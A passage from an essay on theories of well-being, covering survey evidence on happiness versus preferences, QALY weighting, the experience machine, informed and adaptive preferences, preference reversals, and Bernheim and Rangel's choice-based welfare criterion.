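Status, public goods and virtues like generosity all ranked near the bottom. People may have understated their interest in status because admitting to it looks bad. Benjamin and colleagues had respondents rate how embarrassing it would be to openly want each aspect, and these ratings explained 15% of the variation in the estimates. Correcting for them left the order of the aspects mostly unchanged, with a rank correlation of .94.

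These results make it very hard to believe that people choose only what will make them happy, but they are weaker evidence about what is good for people. A parent who would give up a lot of her own happiness for her child's health is mainly thinking of the child. As with the gift of the sandwich, her preference shows what she cares about, but not necessarily what is better for her. Among the aspects at the top of the list, people's preferences for financial security and their own health are better evidence of what is good for them.

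It is also unclear what the happiness questions measured. Respondents had to imagine being a few points happier with nothing else in their lives changed. Since most people expect money and health to affect their happiness, some may have included the happiness they expected from money in the value they placed on it. That would raise the estimate for money and make happiness look less important than it is.

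### Should governments maximise experienced utility?

Governments often need to know what something without a market price, such as a quiet street, is worth to people. Economists can ask people what they would pay for it, and the answers are called stated preferences. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored judging policies instead by how people feel while living with the results. They argued that stated preferences reflect people's errors in forecasting their feelings, such as overlooking how they will adapt and focusing too much on one thing. A survey about traffic noise makes people think about traffic noise, which may inflate the amount they say they would pay for quiet.

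Kahneman and Sugden considered the day reconstruction method as a possible replacement. In this method, people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt during each one. A government could then compare how people on quiet and noisy streets felt during their days, without asking anyone to imagine moving.

The proposal deals well with forecasting errors, but it would also disregard preferences that don't depend on any forecast, including those of the students who chose women's freedoms over their own expected happiness. If those students had predicted their feelings correctly, a government that counted only experience would have to treat the loss of these freedoms as an improvement for them. Accepting that requires a separate value judgment, that only feelings matter.

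### Whose rating of an illness should count?

Health economists face the same problem when they compare treatments. They often use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a weight for the person's health, usually from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). The weights mostly come from members of the public, who read descriptions of illnesses and imagine having them. According to *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, patients tend to rate their own condition higher than the public rates a description of it.

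The difference can change which treatments a health service pays for, and not always to the benefit of patients. Suppose the public gives life in a wheelchair a weight of 0.6 and people who use wheelchairs give it 0.8:

| Treatment | Value using the public's weight | Value using patients' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Restores full health for ten years | 4 QALYs | 2 QALYs |
| Extends a wheelchair user's life by ten years | 6 QALYs | 8 QALYs |

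Using the patients' weight halves the value of curing the condition, because patients rate it as less severe. It also raises the value of saving the life of someone who has the condition by a third.

The British and Dutch health agencies use the public's ratings, while a Swedish agency prefers patients' ratings, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*. Patients know what their condition is like. Members of the public tend to picture the shock of becoming disabled and overlook how people adapt afterwards, as *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* explains. However, patients might underrate their health because a lower rating could help them get treatment, as *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* mentions.

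A common argument for using the public's ratings is that the public pays for the health service. That is a reason to let the public decide how the money is spent, but it doesn't show that the public's ratings are accurate. Taxpayers could decide how much to spend on a condition after learning how people with that condition rate their own lives, instead of guessing how those people feel.

Adaptation is harder to judge. A patient who can no longer walk may feel as cheerful as before because she has found other things to enjoy, or because she has stopped hoping for what she lost. If how she feels is all that matters for her good, she has recovered most of it either way. If being able to walk matters in itself, her high rating of her condition leaves out part of the loss, and the public's lower rating may be closer to the truth even though the public mispredicts her mood.

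### Happiness or health?

Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,008 people in Britain and the United States to choose between these goods directly. One version offered two equally long lives. Life A was "You feel happy. You have poor physical health", and Life B had excellent health but no happiness. Among people who received no further information, about 43% in each country chose Life B. When Life A was described as satisfying or worthwhile instead of happy, more than half chose health.

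The question stated how the person would feel in each life, so respondents didn't need to forecast it, but some seem to have done so anyway. Half the sample first read that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. In the United States, reading this raised the share choosing the happy life from 57% to 62%, even though the question already said that the sick person was happy. Presumably, some respondents found it hard to believe that the sick person was happy.

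Respondents' own health made much more difference. People in poor physical health were about 34 percentage points more likely to choose well-being for themselves than similar people in excellent health. They may have learned that illness is bearable, or come to put more weight on the good things still open to them. Happier people were also more likely to choose happiness. Adler and colleagues summarise this as a preference for "the devil you know".

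A health service that tried only to maximise happiness would go against the stated preferences of nearly half of these people. But those preferences are not a very stable guide either, because many of the same people might choose differently if they fell ill.

### Why Kahneman changed his mind

Kahneman later gave up happiness research. In a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, he said he no longer thought that people try to maximise happiness: "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives." He added that pursuing satisfaction leads in completely different directions from pursuing happiness.

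His reason concerns what people are aiming for, not whether researchers can measure feelings, and it doesn't invalidate his earlier experiments. The students who put their hands in cold water wanted the less unpleasant trial and picked the wrong one. Someone choosing a career may not be looking for the most pleasant one, in which case choosing a less pleasant one isn't a mistake by her own standards.

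The survey evidence partly supports him. Benjamin and colleagues found that the Denver patients' choices went against predicted life satisfaction 11% of the time and predicted happiness 17% of the time. The medical students' choices were also closer to their predicted satisfaction than to their predicted happiness. But people don't seem to maximise satisfaction alone either, since some choices went against it, and in *What Do People Want?* an extra point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice as much as an extra point of the average aspect.

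Kahneman's reason counts against happiness as a measure of what is good for people only if we also assume that people's aims define their good or are at least evidence of it. Hedonists, who believe that a person's good consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, can accept everything he said about people's aims and still reject that assumption.

### The experience machine and the hedonist's reply

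The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You would float in a tank while it stimulated your brain, and you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. If only experience mattered to how well our lives go, it would be odd to refuse.

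A hedonist's best reply is that the refusal shows what people want, which may not be what is good for them. Many people would refuse out of concern for others, such as children who need them. Others may not fully accept the terms of the story and may worry that the machine will break down, just as some of Adler and colleagues' respondents seemed to doubt that a sick person could be happy. People are also attached to the lives they have. Suppose you learned that you had been in the machine all along and could leave for a real life among strangers. If you would hesitate, some of your reluctance to plug in probably comes from this attachment rather than from the value of reality.

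Hedonists can also explain why people want things other than pleasure. Those who care about their friends or their work for its own sake often enjoy life more than those who keep checking whether they are enjoying it. So people who want to be happy benefit from developing other aims, and these aims persist even when pursuing them no longer adds to their happiness. This fits the finding that happiness predicted the students' choices better than anything else, while purpose and control still had some effect.

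A weaker reply is that the surveys didn't measure some of the happiness people were expecting. A student might take the practical career because he thinks it will make him happier at fifty. If so, his answer about happiness over his whole life should match his choice better than his answer about the first few minutes after choosing. But among the Cornell students, the answers to each question failed to match choices 22% of the time.

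The hedonist's stronger replies show that we can't simply infer what is good for people from what they choose, but they don't show that pleasure is the only thing that is good for people. Even if other aims began as means to pleasure, that doesn't make them worthless now. Pleasure itself may have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but no hedonist concludes that survival is the only real good.

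These replies also don't help with the pianist who knows she would enjoy life more as an accountant. A hedonist has to say that she prefers the worse life, but he can't point to any fact she has overlooked.

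## Can preferences define what is good for a person if they can be wrong?

The pianist who would enjoy her life more as an accountant knows the relevant facts and has made up her mind. Few preferences are that well founded. People want medicines that won't work, crave drugs they wish they could give up, and stop wanting things they have no hope of getting. So anyone who thinks that preferences define a person's good has to say which preferences count. Philosophers have proposed increasingly strict criteria, and the stricter the criterion, the less a person's stated preferences are enough to establish what is good for them.

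### Actual preferences

The simplest theory defines what is good for a person as whatever they actually prefer. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi raises the standard objection with the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A would be the best treatment and medicine B would do almost nothing for him, but Ron prefers B because he wrongly believes it is the best. If his actual preferences define what is good for him, B is better for him than A.

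A defender of actual preferences has a good reply. Ron wants B only because he wants to get well, which is also an actual preference, and B would frustrate it. If the theory counts only what people want for its own sake, it can explain Ron's mistake without appealing to what he would want if he knew more. The same reply applies to the students in the cold-water experiment, who wanted the less painful trial but picked the other one.

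The reply fails when someone is wrong about a thing he wants for its own sake. For example, a man may long to sail alone across an ocean because he has a false idea of what it is like. Other wants seem not to express the person at all. Harsanyi mentions people with a compulsion to wash their hands many times a day, and people who talk themselves into fashionable tastes. He calls such preferences spurious and leaves them out. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it genuinely appealing. A compulsive hand-washer is disposed to wash his hands again but may not find it appealing.

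Strong desires cause a further problem. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines offering to inject you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but gives you an intense desire, every morning, for another dose, which you will always have. Hardly anyone would accept the offer, but the injection would benefit you if your good were the total of your satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, because you would satisfy an intense desire every day.

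Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which concern a person's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, and they have already taken the morning cravings into account in forming that preference. A more obvious solution is to ignore any desire that the person would rather not have, but this would imply that agony isn't bad for someone, because a person in agony strongly wants it to stop and would rather not have that desire either.

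If Parfit is right, someone's choices can be a worse guide to her good than what she says. An addict's purchases would suggest that the drug ranks near the top of her preferences. Her global preference might show only in her statements, or in her asking a doctor for help, which Harsanyi treats as a sign that an addict seriously wants to stop.

### Preferences about one's own life

Some preferences seem irrelevant to a person's good even though nothing is wrong with them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but Parfit never sees him again or learns of the recovery. It is hard to believe that the recovery made Parfit's own life better.

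A natural response is to count only preferences about one's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. But it can be hard to tell which preferences those are. Suppose an exile who can't contact his children wants their lives to go well, and one of them dies in an avalanche. The Success Theory implies that this is not bad for him if he never finds out. He might object that he wanted to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit answers that this is not really a desire about his own life. Similarly, nothing happens to Confucius when a man today cuts himself shaving, even though it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later did so.

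The verdict changes if the exile tried to prepare his children for life and their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them. He has then failed at one of his own aims, being a good parent. On the Success Theory this is bad for him even if he never knows, and Parfit thinks the theory should also count it as bad for him if the children's lives go wrong only after he is dead.

This distinction helps interpret the survey in which parents valued their children's health 67 times as much as the average aspect of well-being. Part of that preference is about the child, but part may be about succeeding as a parent, and the Success Theory would count that part towards the parent's own good. The survey did not separate the two parts. A complete record of the exile's feelings would not show his failure as a parent either, because that failure never affects how he feels.

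### Informed preferences

A person's preferences about their own life can still rest on ignorance. Harsanyi therefore defines a person's good by their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's informed preference is for medicine A. James Griffin developed a similar theory in his 1986 book *Well-Being*, which counts only the desires a person forms by appreciating what the things desired are really like.

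Peter Railton gives the most detailed version of this view in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable, craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and who reasons without defects. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so on Railton's account clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

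Lonnie's good depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information, but he might well want Lonnie to get more. When advising Lonnie, he can also allow for Lonnie's limits, such as how unpleasant Lonnie would find the liquids.

One objection is that someone with unlimited knowledge and reasoning power would be too different from Lonnie to speak for him. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that a self with radically different mental capacities is another individual. Fumagalli tries to avoid this problem by distinguishing informed preferences from ideal ones. Ideal preferences require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, whereas real people can form informed preferences, which need not be perfectly consistent. Lonnie only needs to learn that he is dehydrated to have an informed preference about milk.

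Fumagalli defends the conditions he imposes by pointing to what happens to people who violate them. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If she prefers C to A instead, she might pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C. She would then have what she started with, but less money.

These conditions don't rule out strange preferences. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. If the man knows that he could achieve great things in mathematics and still prefers counting grass, an informed-preference theory implies that counting grass is the better life for him. It also implies that the best life for a fully informed sadist could be one of undetected cruelty.

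Fumagalli replies that many cases are not disputed, and that other theories of welfare have disputed cases of their own. This is a fair defence of using informed preferences in economics, where cases like the imagined grass-counter are rare, but a weaker defence of the claim that informed preferences define a person's good. As Parfit points out, someone who admits that the grass-counter is wrong about his own good has given up that claim, even if no such person exists. Informed preferences would then be very reliable evidence of what is good for people, which is the evidential view.

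A consistent defender should therefore accept that counting grass is best for this man. This is less absurd than it sounds, because he has considered mathematics, isn't interested in it, and loves his lawns. We can think he is wasting his talent without thinking he would be better off doing work he doesn't care about. Likewise, the sadist's life may be good for him even if it is terrible in every other respect.

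Fumagalli also points out that the theory is compatible with health, friendship and knowledge being good in themselves. Its defenders can say that friendship benefits a person for its own sake, and that it does so because she has an informed preference for it. An objective-list theorist would reverse the explanation and say that she wants friends because friendship is good for her. The two sides may disagree about this explanation even if they agree about what is good in every actual life.

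Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that something is good for a person because a fully informed version of that person would want it for them. In Zhuang's example, David is alone and unhappy in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If we can tell that a fully informed David would want him to go only because we already know that music is good for David, the theory is circular. If we appeal instead to his present love of music, his good depends on the desires he happens to have, which Railton wanted to avoid. And if the informed David would love music but the actual David feels nothing for it, it is unclear why the actual David should care what the informed David wants.

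The charge of circularity seems the weakest part of this argument, because there can be a fact about what David would want after learning more, even if nobody else can work it out. The gap between David and his informed self is a more serious problem. Telling Lonnie about dehydration changes his mind about milk but nothing else about him, whereas people can acquire some information only by becoming a different sort of person.

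### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Preferences are adaptive when people stop wanting things because they can't have them, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Hersch recounts the economist Amartya Sen's examples of a beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife who might all judge that their lives are going well. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats such adaptation as a problem for theories that equate well-being with either happiness or satisfied desires, since people can end up content with very little.

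Suppose a woman who never went to school says she doesn't want to learn to read. An actual-preference theory implies that she loses nothing by being illiterate, unless reading would help her get something else she wants. An informed-preference theorist can point out that she has little idea what reading would be like or what it would let her do. If she would want to read once she knew, then on this view reading is good for her, whatever she says now.

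But she might learn all this and still not want it. If people have told her since childhood that books are not for women, a vivid description of reading may not undo that. The theory could then exclude preferences that people form under unjust or deprived conditions, but everybody's preferences have a history. A violinist's daughter may love the violin only because she grew up with it, and nobody thinks her preference is suspect. We seem to need a prior judgment that illiteracy is bad for people to explain why upbringing disqualifies the illiterate woman's preference but not the violinist's daughter's. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, begins from the point that any defence of universal norms has to distinguish among the things people actually desire.

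A constitutive theorist has one more reply that doesn't rely on such a judgment, which is to ask whether the woman would disown her preference if she learned how she came to have it. Perhaps she wanted to go to school as a girl, and stopped wanting it because the disappointment was too painful. She might disown the preference if she learned this, whereas the violinist's daughter would probably be grateful for her upbringing. This test uses only the woman's own attitudes. It will identify many adaptive preferences, but not those of someone who approves of having been brought up to want less.

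A model trained on the woman's statements and choices would reproduce her adapted preferences. Women with similar backgrounds who did learn to read might provide better evidence, much as a stranger's report of an experience can predict how a person will feel about it better than the person's own imagination. If nearly all of them are glad they learned, she probably would be too. But reading also changed those women, and some of what they now value may come from that change.

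### Choices that change what a person wants

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem famous in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that transformative experiences teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and change her core preferences or goals. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, does only the first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes Paul's point that other people's descriptions can't tell you what durian tastes like or how you will value the taste. Having a child can do both. A woman deciding whether to become a mother doesn't know what it will be like, and motherhood may change what she cares about.

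If a person's preferences define what is good for her, it matters which preferences count. A woman deciding whether to have a child may prefer her freedom today. If she has a child, she may come to prefer family life so strongly that she can't imagine having chosen otherwise. If she doesn't, she may remain just as satisfied with her decision.

Parfit gives the example of staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party. He never regrets staying at home, but he would not have regretted going to the party either. If a lack of regret showed that the chosen evening was better, each evening would have been better than the other. To avoid this contradiction, a theory needs to take into account the preferences a person would have had under every option. Parfit suggests comparing the strength of these preferences. If he would be very glad to have stayed at home and only mildly glad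 to have gone to the party, *King Lear* gave him the better evening.

Comparing the strength of preferences works less well for parenthood. Parents may be gladder about their choice than childless people are about theirs because parenthood creates intense attachments. The drug in Parfit's addiction case also creates intense desires, and nobody thinks that is a reason to take it. Appealing to global preferences solved the addiction case because the addict would prefer to be free of the drug whether or not she took it. But the would-be mother's preference about her whole life may depend on whether she has a child.

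Harsanyi's theory avoids the conflict by using only the person's present informed preferences, which can include a preference about how much weight her later attitudes should get. She might want to choose whatever she will be gladdest about, or she might be horrified at the thought of becoming someone who no longer cares about her work. But her present preferences are informed only if she grasps what both lives would be like, and Paul argues that she can't do this beforehand. The philosophers Connie Rosati and David Sobel have questioned whether even an idealised person could experience very different lives and compare them fairly, since living one may change how the others seem.

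The most reasonable conclusion is that on a constitutive theory there is sometimes no fact about which life would be better for a person. This limits how far a forecast can guide a choice. A model might correctly predict that the woman will be glad if she has a child, but that is no reason to have one if the model would also correctly predict that she will be glad if she doesn't.

### What follows from idealising preferences

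Most choices don't transform the person who makes them. For these choices, an informed-preference theory holds that a person's good depends on what she would want after learning the facts and thinking them over, so what she says she wants today is only evidence of her good. Railton accepts this. He writes that the ideal self's ranking lets us treat actual wants as "better or worse approximations of what is best" for the person. Harsanyi likewise calls informed preferences theoretical constructs, because nobody can observe them directly.

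When Lonnie asks for milk, he is in effect estimating what Lonnie-Plus would want for him. A nurse who tests him for dehydration may have a better estimate. A constitutive theorist has good reason to trust the nurse, and for the same reason would trust a statistical model that predicted informed preferences better than people's present statements do. So both the constitutive and the evidential view allow a model to correct what people say about their own good.

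The two views still disagree if Lonnie learns that he is dehydrated, thinks it over and prefers the milk anyway, perhaps because the taste of home matters more to him than a bad night. His preference would then prove the model wrong on an informed-preference theory, but not on the evidential view.

Railton's version comes closer to the evidential view than the others. He holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them for him. Lonnie-Plus wants them for Lonnie because he knows those facts. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a perfectly informed physicist who judges that a radioactive sample has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The physicist's judgment is bound to be correct, but it does not give the sample that chance.

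Testing a model's corrections is harder than testing its film recommendations. Chen and colleagues could compare each forecast on MovieLens with a later rating, but no one can observe a fully informed preference. On Fumagalli's less demanding version, researchers could get close by informing people and asking them again. Railton warns that this might change what researchers are trying to measure, because information can change a person's psychology, and even reflecting on a preference tends to affect the preference she expresses. A model would also have to learn from how people change their minds, because one that learned only from their first answers would predict that Lonnie wants milk.

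### Can preferences be good evidence if nobody says what welfare is?

Hausman and McPherson treat self-interested, well-judged preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, which they leave undefined, so they don't need to find the right kind of preference to define it. The cases of the exile's children and the cured stranger are not counterexamples to this view, since those preferences are not self-interested. Hausman and McPherson can also treat adaptation as a sign of poor judgment. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) accepts the implication that there is little reason to satisfy preferences where they are not good evidence of welfare.

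The view that preferences are evidence of what is good for a person depends on that evidence being good enough to guide policy. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that nobody has yet shown this. Defenders would have to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable, or at least that they are the best evidence available. Checking how often preferences are wrong requires some other way to tell what is good for a person, just as checking a thermometer requires some other way to tell the temperature. Without a theory of welfare, it isn't clear what that other way could be.

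Hausman relies instead on platitudes about what makes a life better or worse. Hersch argues that these settle the easy cases, in which economists hardly need to study anyone's choices. We can't use them to determine whether cotton or polyester school uniforms are better for children, or whether people benefit from having to buy health insurance. Hersch suggests that, on the most charitable reading, platitudes work like a calibration test. If people choose well in cases where we know the answer, we can trust their choices in similar cases where we don't.

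Life-satisfaction surveys can pass the same test, although trivial things sometimes sway people's answers. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being happier with their lives as a whole. Such surveys can also conflict with people's choices, and Hersch gives the Easterlin paradox as one example. The economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but the link between income and happiness is much weaker between countries and over time. Other economists dispute this, but if he is right, people's choices give a government far more reason to pursue economic growth than their reported satisfaction does, and platitudes can't settle which of the two it should rely on.

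Railton's theory suggests a partial answer to Sarch. Lonnie might happen to drink some clear liquid, feel better, and gradually come to want it whenever he feels unwell. Where people try something often and soon feel the effects, their preferences can improve, so there is some reason to trust them even without a full theory of welfare. We would expect people to be better at choosing breakfast than at choosing a career. But this answer assumes that feeling better is a sign of being better off, which is a small part of a theory of welfare.

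Fumagalli uses the same weakness to argue for his own view. He thinks it is hard to establish whether preferences are reliable evidence without assuming some theory of welfare, and he notes that Hausman admits the conditions for treating them as evidence often aren't met. This difficulty is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that the theory should be about informed preferences. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that the reasoning that took Harsanyi from actual to informed preferences leads to happiness if we carry it further. People can be irrational as well as uninformed, for instance when they give too little weight to their future welfare. Calling that irrational seems to assume that welfare is something other than what they prefer.

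### What if there is no preference until someone asks?

Both views assume that a person has a preference, or a good, that her answer might get right or wrong. Some psychologists think people often construct their preferences while answering. Hausman accepts in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* that choices often depend on evaluations people make "on the fly".

The best-known evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They had 173 students choose between pairs of hypothetical bets with almost equal average payoffs, such as these:

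| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Later, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott were sceptical and repeated the experiment with real money in 1979, but the reversals remained.

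Suppose a student prefers the safer bet but values it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. She should be willing to pay $5 for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that for $3.50, which would leave her with no bet and $1.50 less than she started with. Her answers can't all express one ranking. A model could predict every one of them perfectly, but we couldn't learn from its accuracy which bet is better for her.

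People's explanations of their choices may not settle the matter either. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the switch at the time in about 13% of these trials, or at most 26% if we include people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings.

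This weakens the earlier suggestion that a woman who favours higher taxes but opposes inheritance tax can usually tell us whether her answer was a slip, because she may sincerely give an explanation she has just made up. But the experiment doesn't show that the participants had no preference when they first chose. They may have liked one face slightly more and then forgotten which. The choice was also between strangers' faces and had no consequences, whereas someone given the wrong job would very likely notice.

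If no preference existed before the question, the answer did not estimate one, so a model can only predict the answer that each way of asking will produce. On an actual-preference theory, there is then no fact about which bet was better for the student before she answered. An informed-preference theorist could hope that she would settle on one ranking once she saw the conflict. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people who realise that their choices are intransitive are willing to revise them. This gives the hope some support, but a person who resolves a conflict may be making up her mind for the first time rather than discovering what she wanted all along.

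Fumagalli replies, more persuasively, that such conflicts usually leave much of a person's ranking intact. Someone whose price for a bet varies between $3.50 and $5 still clearly prefers the bet to $1, and $10 to the bet. Economists can therefore work with a range instead of a single value, and some have developed methods for this. The evidence for constructed preferences is strongest when the options are close or unfamiliar. A very precise forecast of what is best for someone is suspect in those cases, because the precision may come from how the question was asked.

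### Opportunity instead of corrected preferences

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, criticised economists who assume that people have consistent preferences underneath their errors. On this view, each person contains a rational chooser whose wishes are distorted by psychological errors, and the economist's job is to remove the distortion. Sugden thinks that psychology gives no general reason to believe in this inner chooser.

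A diner may take cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there instead. She knows what cake and fruit are, and she needn't have made any error of reasoning. Cake appeals to her more when it is in front of her. If we gave her unlimited powers of reasoning and left her other feelings unchanged, she might still want whichever came first. So we can't use the idea of good reasoning to identify one preference as her true one and the other as a mistake caused by the display.

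Fumagalli replies that his theory doesn't assume an inner rational agent. It states conditions that preferences must meet, and economists can check whether a preference meets them without that assumption. This answers the charge that the theory rests on bad psychology, but it doesn't settle which dessert is better for the diner, because her preference for cake and her preference for fruit may both meet the conditions. Fumagalli could say that neither is better for her, which seems right for a choice of dessert. That answer would be more troubling if her pension or her medical treatment depended on the order of the options on a form.

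Sugden's alternative, set out in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. He argues that it is in each person's interest to be able to get whatever she might want, whether or not her wants are consistent. A counter with both cake and fruit serves the diner better than one with only fruit, and nobody has to work out which she really prefers. Sugden would apply the same reasoning to the student who loses $1.50 on the bets. She made each trade because she wanted to at the time, and he thinks a responsible person accepts her past choices as her own, even when she would now choose differently.

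This standard works well for adaptive preferences. If a school opens to women, a woman who has learned not to want an education gains an opportunity, and we don't need to establish what she would want if she had grown up elsewhere. The standard works less well for people who want fewer options. Parfit's addict might ask a friend to lock the drug away, and if more opportunity is always better, it is hard to explain why the friend should agree. The standard also can't rank two arrangements that each offer something the other lacks, unless someone decides which opportunities matter more.

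Above all, the opportunity standard does not determine which dessert would be better for the diner. Sugden is mostly concerned with what economists should recommend to people who will then choose for themselves. Someone who wants advice, or who has to decide for a patient who can't speak, still needs some idea of what is good for the person.

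## Can mistakes be found in choices without a separate measure of welfare?

People who advise someone, or decide for her, often have little evidence besides her past choices. A model trained on those choices learns to predict her next one, even when it is a mistake. If she has always bought the insurance policy with the misleading brochure, an accurate model will predict that she will buy it again, and nothing in the data marks those purchases as errors. Before the model can advise her to choose differently, someone has to decide which of her choices to disregard.

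A separate measure of a person's welfare would help identify mistakes in her choices, but the measures proposed so far have required either a disputed value judgment or something nobody can observe, such as her fully informed preferences. So economists have looked for mistakes using only her choices, or her choices together with evidence about what she understood when she made them.

### Ranking only what a person's choices agree on

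Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choices as the guide to welfare but follow them only where they don't conflict. They describe a decision by the set of available options, $X$, and an "ancillary condition", $d$. This is a circumstance that may affect the choice although it isn't part of what the person gets, such as the time of day or the order of items on a form. $C(X,d)$ stands for whatever she is willing to choose in that situation. An option $x$ ranks above an option $y$, written $x\,P^*y$, when

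$$y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available}$$

In words, $x$ ranks above $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when she could have $x$, whatever else is on offer.

Suppose a woman has supper at a café where she can order in the morning or wait until the evening. These are her orders:

| Available | Ordering in the morning | Ordering in the evening |
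|---|---|---|
| Cake and salad | Salad | Cake |
| Cake and soup | Cake | Cake |
| Salad and soup | Salad | Salad |
| Cake, salad and soup | Salad | Cake |

She never orders soup when cake or salad is available, so both rank above soup. But she sometimes orders cake when she could have salad and sometimes does the reverse, so these two stay unranked. An adviser who uses this criterion can tell her not to have the soup but can't tell her whether to choose cake or salad.

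The ranking can't be circular. Suppose cake ranked above salad, salad above soup, and soup above cake. Offered all three, she would have to choose one, but she never chooses an option that ranks below another on the menu, and here all three would. The criterion also never overrules a choice, since an option she picks in any situation that counts can't rank below anything else that was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other criterion with this property ranks fewer options than theirs does.

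Options can be unranked without being equally good, and adding money to one of them shows how far apart they might be. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, suggest that even if we cannot rank pizza and salad for a woman, we might still be able to say that she is better off with salad and 50 cents than with pizza, and worse off with salad than with pizza and 75 cents. If the least a man will accept for his football tickets varies between $50 and $60 depending on how someone asks, then using the tickets is worth $50 to $60 to him. Fumagalli recommended this kind of range for people whose preferences depend on the question.

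Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices guide welfare judgments "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". They don't claim that choices reveal a hidden preference, so they don't need to assume the inner rational agent that Sugden criticised, or to explain the conflict between cake and salad.

The criterion ranks one option below another only if the person never chooses it over the other, so if the woman once orders soup by pressing the wrong button, soup no longer ranks below cake or salad. In a record of thousands of clicks, slips like this could leave hardly any pair of options ranked. A mistake that someone makes every time instead produces a clear but wrong ranking. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine Norman, who prefers oranges to bananas and bananas to apples but always mistakes apples for oranges. He consistently takes apples over bananas, so the criterion ranks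 apples higher. To avoid this, an analyst has to remove the mistaken choices before applying the criterion.

### Which choices deserve trust?

Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences is circular if we infer those preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes. Bernheim and Taubinsky avoid this by calling a choice a mistake only if the person would choose differently among the same options in some other situation, and her original choice, unlike the other one, rested on a misunderstanding of the options that conflicts with the information she had.

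Norman's case meets both conditions. He takes the banana if someone labels the fruit, and we can ask him what he thought the apple was. We can therefore identify his mistake without measuring how well his life is going or taking a view on whether bananas are good for him.

The woman who orders cake in the evening is different, because she knows exactly what cake and salad are. Many people would call her evening order weakness of will. Bernheim and Taubinsky reply that this assumes her morning order expresses her real aim. Someone could as easily say that she is happiest living in the moment and thinks too much when she plans ahead. They accept objections to a choice that rest on a misunderstanding, where the person was wrong about what she could do or what would follow. They reject the objection that she had the wrong aims. They think it is hard to show that she failed to pick the best option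 by her own standard without first assuming what that standard is.

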